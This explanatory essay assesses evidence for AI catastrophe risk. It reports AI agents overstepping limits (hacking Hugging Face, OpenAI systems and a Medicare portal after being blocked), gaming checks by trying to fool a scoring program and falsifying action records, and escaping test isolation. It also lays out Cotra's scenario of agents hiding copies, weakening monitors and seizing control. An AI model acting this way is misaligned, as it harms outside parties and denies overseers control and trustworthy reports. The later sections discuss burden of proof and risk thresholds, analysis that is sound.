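In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but agents found ways to communicate and get online before the break-in.

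About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had tasks impossible to complete as intended. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI had never turned that check on, so the attack couldn't improve their scores.

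Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other software. OpenAI says its customers' data and products weren't affected.

The evidence for this incident is unusually good. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote as they reasoned. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

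Their investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large volume of material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the period up to 13 July. This leaves out most of the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, for which readers depend mainly on the company's account.

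The incident supports a limited form of the conduct claim. AI agents harmed an outside company in ways nobody had asked for. Before going ahead, some of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. But they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they aimed to hurt people or to control any systems beyond those they needed to pass it.

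### Anthropic and Medicare

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. These figures come from Anthropic's own disclosure. The breaches support the same limited version of the conduct claim as the Hugging Face attack, and they make it harder to blame one company's carelessness.

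An incident in Australia in June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't fit the objection that all these models had been told to hack something and merely hit the wrong target. The Los Angeles Times columnist raised a similar objection when he blamed the agents' handlers. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics website run by Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and read files that weren't public.

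An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare web portal but did little damage. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. It also created a small test file on the server. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had its own security testers confirm the flaw and rated the incident's impact as "low". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

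OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was more worrying than the damage. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff found the email the next afternoon. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

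The Medicare incident is better evidence for the conduct claim than the Hugging Face incident, even though the attack was much smaller. The agent had an ordinary research task, and a person doing the same job would normally have stopped when the website refused. But the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the website was old. The incident shows that an agent may break rules to finish a harmless task, but not how often the products that customers use would do so.

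Such incidents are rare compared with the amount of work agents do. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs and has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. If it searched two billion runs, that is nearly 20 million runs for each organisation notified. But a low rate can still produce many incidents when agents run this often, and the search may miss incidents the company doesn't know how to look for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

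### People with AI tools

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. On 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attack that led it to take many online services down. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible, but this was not the finding of a completed investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The DWP says it paid regular benefits and pensions as normal and has found no evidence that it lost customers' data.

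The NCSC says the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known kinds of weakness and gave criminals no abilities they couldn't have had before. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This evidence supports the misuse half of the conduct claim, but suggests more of the familiar kinds of harm, at least for now.

### From stolen files to deaths

Nobody is known to have died because of the attacks on Hugging Face, Medicare or the DWP. But cyberattacks can cause physical harm. British meat suppliers said in November that their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software used by supermarkets, according to Head Topics' *UK Department for Work and Pensions confirms deliberate cyberattack took services offline*. The article doesn't mention any role for AI. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital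 trusts later confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

The worst known cyberattacks fall far short of a catastrophe. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. To kill many people, a blackout would have to cover whole countries and last for weeks, so that water, food and medicine ran out. An attacker would need either to damage equipment that is slow to replace or to keep breaking in faster than people could make repairs.

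AI might help with the second of these, because agents are cheap to run and can work continuously. Of AISI's published tests, Cooling Tower, the simulated network with industrial equipment, comes closest to measuring the first. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that such networks aren't safe merely because they control machines, but the simulation was small and undefended. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malicious software will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack would cause serious disruption, but the forecast implies nothing about deaths on the scale of a tenth of humanity.

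Causing a catastrophe through pathogens or nuclear war takes more than hacking skill. It might also take a working laboratory, for example, or a leader who misreads an attack. The year's incidents show that one barrier, the security of ordinary computer systems, is weaker than many people thought. They therefore barely change the case for the severity claim.

### An early warning or a contained failure?

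Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the more alarming view of the Hugging Face attack. She had expected a few agents to be stealing answers, but found that hundreds had worked together for days, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small, successful falsifications. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

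She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the company, and eventually seize power once governments and armies depended on AI. She fears that future agents will hide better, so this may be the last clear warning.

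Cotra's first step is plausible after what happened in July, but "50% of the way" isn't a measurement. A reader of her post listed possible ways to complete a takeover, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. Her later steps also require people to keep supplying computing power and handing over control without noticing. The July agents showed no ability to survive on their own. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down when many of their runs ended.

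Others see an engineering failure, because OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were communicating, but the people who responded to an earlier security problem in July didn't know how serious it was. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. The company has since promised stricter isolation and more monitoring.

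This account explains how the agents got out, but only partly why they tried. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems and send unauthorised messages had become more common during training. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so the agents learned to cheat more. Better isolation wouldn't remove that tendency, which is one reason researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

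Some evidence suggests that AI models have become more likely to carry out attacks they weren't asked for. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Even if engineers can contain such failures for now, they may be a warning if the next models are more likely to repeat them.

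If poor isolation was the main problem, such incidents should become rarer as companies improve isolation, even while their models get better at hacking. The Medicare breach isn't a test of this, because it happened before the new controls. If Cotra is right, agents will find new ways out or become better at hiding. The number of reported incidents could fall in either case, so few reports in 2027 would be reassuring only if independent investigators had been free to search for incidents the companies missed.

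## How strong must the evidence be before anyone acts?

Sceptics often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Proponents often make the opposite demand, that AI companies prove their systems safe before releasing them. Nobody can currently prove that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. If governments took both demands literally, they could not restrict AI companies, and the companies could not release new models.

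Sagan's rule is sound advice about what to believe. By the odds formula, raising the probability of a claim to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million if the claim starts at one in a million, but only 9 if it starts at 10%. But people have to agree on which claims are extraordinary before they can use the rule to settle a disagreement. A sceptic finds it extraordinary that software could kill 800 million people. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander calls it the "default hypothesis" that each generation of GPT models will be better than the last, and says nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

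Alexander is right to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that progress is about to stop, since models have been improving for years. But his default assumption that progress will continue supports only part of the claim about timing. We have no comparable trend for how a superintelligence would behave or how many people it could kill, so people who predict catastrophe need separate evidence for those claims.

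### Who has to prove what

Assigning the burden of proof determines who loses when there isn't enough evidence, but it doesn't add any evidence. Criminal courts make the prosecutor prove guilt because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Governments have also assigned the burden differently for different products. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show that it is safe and effective. For decades, though, companies could sell most new industrial chemicals there unless regulators found a reason to stop them.

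Which side has to prove its case can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. They had no statistics on launches at such low temperatures. Boisjoly later testified that managers normally wanted proof that a launch was safe, but that night they wanted proof that it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't provide it, NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven astronauts died.

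Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is worried about exposing people to danger, and so puts the burden of proof on those who claim that an AI system is safe. Their evidence should be stronger when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because they think a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

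Both concerns are legitimate, and they justify different burdens of proof. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions. The companies also hold most of the evidence, and Anthropic removed some of it from METR's report before publication. These are good reasons to make companies produce evidence about their own systems. But anyone who proposes an expensive restriction should have to show that it is worth the cost.

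Literal proof of safety is too much to ask. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests could prove a general-purpose AI system safe, and asks only for records that outsiders can check. Even that would be a big change, because in a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, Navaie found none whose main claim anyone had independently verified. With so few papers in the sample, the true share with verified main claims could still be as high as 28%.

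### A low probability can be enough

People often act on risks that they don't expect to materialise. Most homeowners believe that their house won't burn down this year, and they insure it anyway. The standard for action depends on what a measure costs and how much harm it would prevent:

> the measure pays if: risk > cost ÷ (share of the loss it removes × size of the loss)

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would reduce a 10,000-unit loss by a tenth, saving 1,000 units. It is worth taking if the probability of that loss exceeds 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. If there were 1,000 such dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of happening, guarding against all of them would cost 1,000 units. On average one would happen, and the measure would then save 1,000 units, which equals the cost.

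A person can therefore be 99.8% sure that a catastrophe won't happen and still have good reason to pay for this measure. More expensive measures require a higher probability of catastrophe.

| Cost of removing a tenth of a 10,000-unit loss | Pays if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1% |
| 10 units | 1% |
| 100 units | 10% |
| 1,000 units | Never pays |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives probabilities that can be compared with these thresholds. In May and June 2026, its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow, and at 1% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by then. The 1-unit measure narrowly fails at 0.08%, but is worth ten times its cost at 1%. A reader who gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20% would put the risk at about 0.26%, which justifies the 1-unit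 measure but none of the others in the table.

Preparing for pandemics is an example of a cheap measure. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year, or about $8–16 billion worldwide. If a pandemic that kills 50 million people has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and preparation would prevent a tenth of the deaths, it would save an average of 50,000 lives a year at no more than about $320,000 each. American regulators routinely value a life at more than $10 million. Even after Covid, governments haven't paid for most of this preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject warnings of AI extinction, but they agree with those who give them that society spends far too little on catastrophic risks.

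The formula also needs an estimate of how much a measure would help, and the evidence for that can be weaker than the evidence for the danger. A pause by careful companies might let careless ones take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely. If they are right, no level of risk justifies the restrictions, so someone who wants a pause has to argue that it would reduce the risk, as well as defend their P(doom).

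### Huge stakes and false alarms

If the possible loss has no limit, the threshold falls towards zero and almost any story can justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill more people than have ever lived. You don't believe him, but if he names a large enough number of victims, multiplying it by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth seems to show that you should hand it over. Something similar happens when people count everyone who might ever be born as victims of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that preventing extinction would then have to be everybody's top priority all the time.

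*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. This reply only works if those probabilities are credible, which sceptics dispute. Claiming a high probability isn't enough, since the mugger could also claim that his magic works 10% of the time.

Counting only people who are alive now keeps the threshold for action from falling as someone imagines larger future populations, though the threshold is still low. A measure that does as much harm as the loss of 1,000 lives, but removes a tenth of the risk of killing all 8 billion people, is worth taking if that risk exceeds about one in 800,000. Another approach is to draw red lines. Jackson and colleagues give the example of treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons outright instead of weighing harms against benefits. Negotiators would still need evidence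 of danger to decide which AI systems to ban.

Acting on a false alarm can also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 deaths. If the delay also cut the risk of an event that kills 800 million people by a tenth, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if that risk was above 0.75% to begin with. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the threshold would be 7.5%. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a delay than someone who expects little benefit from it.

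The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, adds that alarm about AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. Officials who follow the formula will also look foolish most of the time. If they take precautions against 1,000 dangers that each have a 0.1% chance of happening, about 999 precautions will seem unnecessary afterwards. People may stop trusting the officials, even though every decision was reasonable.

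### How much is a P(doom) worth?

The formula is little use without a believable probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has one for existential risk from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They say a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of thousands of similar drivers, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

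In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that these two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

A good forecasting record doesn't show which of these people to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such events almost never happen, so the error hardly affects the forecaster's score. With one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably.

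In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and said that estimates were no more rigorous than when they first published it. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a good forecast, but of a geopolitical event whose outcome was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can learn to forecast geopolitical events,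 so the example doesn't answer their argument.

The reply makes a better case with an imaginary example, though partly by accident. A sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the total at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Someone who called the risk "negligible" and said they would be "more concerned" after an attack would not notice the mistake.

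In a comment on the original AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also check that their policies would work if the risk is high. Véliz has a similar problem, because she says the spread of predictions shows people are clueless but also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

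Another reader of the essay asked what the forecasts assume people will do. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to keep their systems under control as part of making a usable product. A low forecast may also assume that governments will step in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Because their low estimates of catastrophe may already assume such restrictions, it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason for governments not to impose them.

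Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. They also estimate the chance of much smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, so people can check some of the forecasts against events.

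AI forecasters may now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how a policy would change a risk. Nobody yet knows how much they have improved. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to AI forecasters, because success on ordinary questions can't show whether they overestimate very rare events. They have probably also read the published human forecasts, so they may not provide an independent check on those forecasts. Checking forecasts of small disasters won't fully show whether forecasts of extinction are accurate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend based on deaths from AI to date would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than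 the systems people fear.

Some figures are also easy to misuse because their definitions are broad. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) adds that such a level would count as "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. But the experts' definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005, so the study doesn't show that these experts expect mass death.

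The unreliability of P(doom) matters much less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers that produced a median P(doom) of 10%, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. All three figures are above 0.1%, so a government could adopt a measure worth taking at that level of risk without choosing between them. If the threshold were 10%, the decision would depend on which figure the government accepted. The AI forecasters' "less than 0.5%" is less helpful because it could mean 0.4% or 0.01%, and only the first is above 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, so their main dispute with proponents is about restricting AI development.

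### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is the chance if the expert's argument is correct. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk has two parts:

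> risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

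Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. Physicists make mistakes in far more than one in 10⁴⁰ arguments, so the full risk must also include the chance that the argument behind that figure is wrong.

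This doesn't make the collider dangerous, because the risk also depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. The 1% used for that may be much too high for an event that nobody has a good reason to expect. If it is one in a million instead, the total risk in the example is two in a billion. A second, independent argument also lowers the risk. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Even if a disaster would then have a 1% chance, the total risk falls to about one in 90 million.

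The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000. Allowing for error in the same way lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. A reader who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 5% if it isn't, should put the overall risk at 50%.

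Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so any forecast that adjusts for that chance is a guess. They are right, but ignoring the chance means guessing that it is zero, which is worse.

### Waiting for better evidence

Governments can seek better evidence instead of either acting at once or doing nothing. Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce it, for example by making companies disclose more and by protecting outside researchers who test their models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 goals for governments to help produce evidence, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more.

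The two groups differ mainly in what worries them. Bommasani and colleagues worry about policy that ignores evidence. Casper and colleagues worry that a very high standard of evidence will lead governments to neglect some risks, and that companies will use it to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s.

The tobacco comparison shows how an industry can abuse demands for more research, but it is less useful for judging the strength of the case against AI. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded from many studies of smokers that smoking causes lung cancer. People who warn of AI catastrophe have no comparable evidence. The leading AI companies also don't behave much like tobacco companies. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development,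 and that Anthropic's prospectus for investors warns of an "existential threat to humanity". But companies list even remote risks in a prospectus for legal reasons, so the warning isn't much evidence of what Anthropic believes.

The first International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments may choose useless or unnecessary measures if they act early on limited evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. The report suggested that early warning systems could help, along with rules that require specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears.

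An example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a measure costs 100 units and would cut the loss from a catastrophe by a tenth, from 10,000 units to 9,000. It is worth taking only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. A government estimates the risk at 5%, and a test due in a year has a one-in-five chance of raising that estimate to 25% and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to zero. If the estimate rises, the measure will prevent an expected loss of 250 units at a cost of 100, a gain of 150. The government should therefore wait, and it should be willing to pay up to 30 units (a fifth of 150) for the test. If there is only an even chance that the result will come in time to act on it, the test is worth 15.

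Stephen Casper has since worked on a related problem with colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center. He told the Harvard Gazette that they had imagined a terrorist attack that used AI and either killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, then tried to work out its likely causes. They think it would most likely involve a poorly protected model or one that anyone can download and run. They hope to help prevent such an attack, or at least to make the debate after one better informed.

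In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The event would not have to be a terrorist attack. Such a disaster would probably lead governments to act, but an attack that killed 50 people would be weak evidence about the risk to 800 million people. Governments are less likely to overreact to such a disaster if they have already decided what they would do.

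### Tests agreed in advance

Proponents and sceptics can also say beforehand what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

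One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded the sceptics, but they said such a demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group said they would be less worried if years of progress went by without one.

Neither group changed its views much during the project, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. An example with invented numbers can show why a good test may narrow the gap so little. Suppose the concerned group gives the finding a 50% chance and the sceptics give it 5%.

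| | Concerned group | Sceptics | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 to 1 |
| Dangerous abilities found | 24% | 1% | 23 points | 24 to 1 |
| None found by 2030 | 16% | 0.07% | 16 points | About 220 to 1 |

If evaluators find the abilities, the sceptics' estimate of the risk rises eightfold. The concerned group's estimate rises by more percentage points, so the difference between the two groups grows even though the ratio shrinks.

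The measures each group would support matter more to a government. With the earlier loss of 10,000 units, the sceptics' original estimate of 0.12% justifies spending 1.2 units to remove a tenth of the risk. At 1%, they should be willing to spend 10. The concerned group should be willing to spend 200 at the start, so the test wouldn't produce agreement on the most expensive measures. But it could persuade sceptics to support measures costing several times as much as they would have accepted before.

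Differing values don't clearly explain the groups' disagreement. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed much more about this century. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both considered human extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Evidence can bear on those questions, but the two groups had 22 participants in total, too few to show how most sceptics or proponents would react to it.

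Good cruxes, meaning events that would change someone's view of AI risk, are hard to find. In a Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed experts to find out what would change their minds. The resulting questions were about nine times as informative as those on existing forecasting platforms.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly matched the description in the 2023 crux, because they showed no ability to survive on their own. The sceptics were waiting for agents to demonstrate all three abilities, and the concerned group has until the end of 2030 to see whether that happens.
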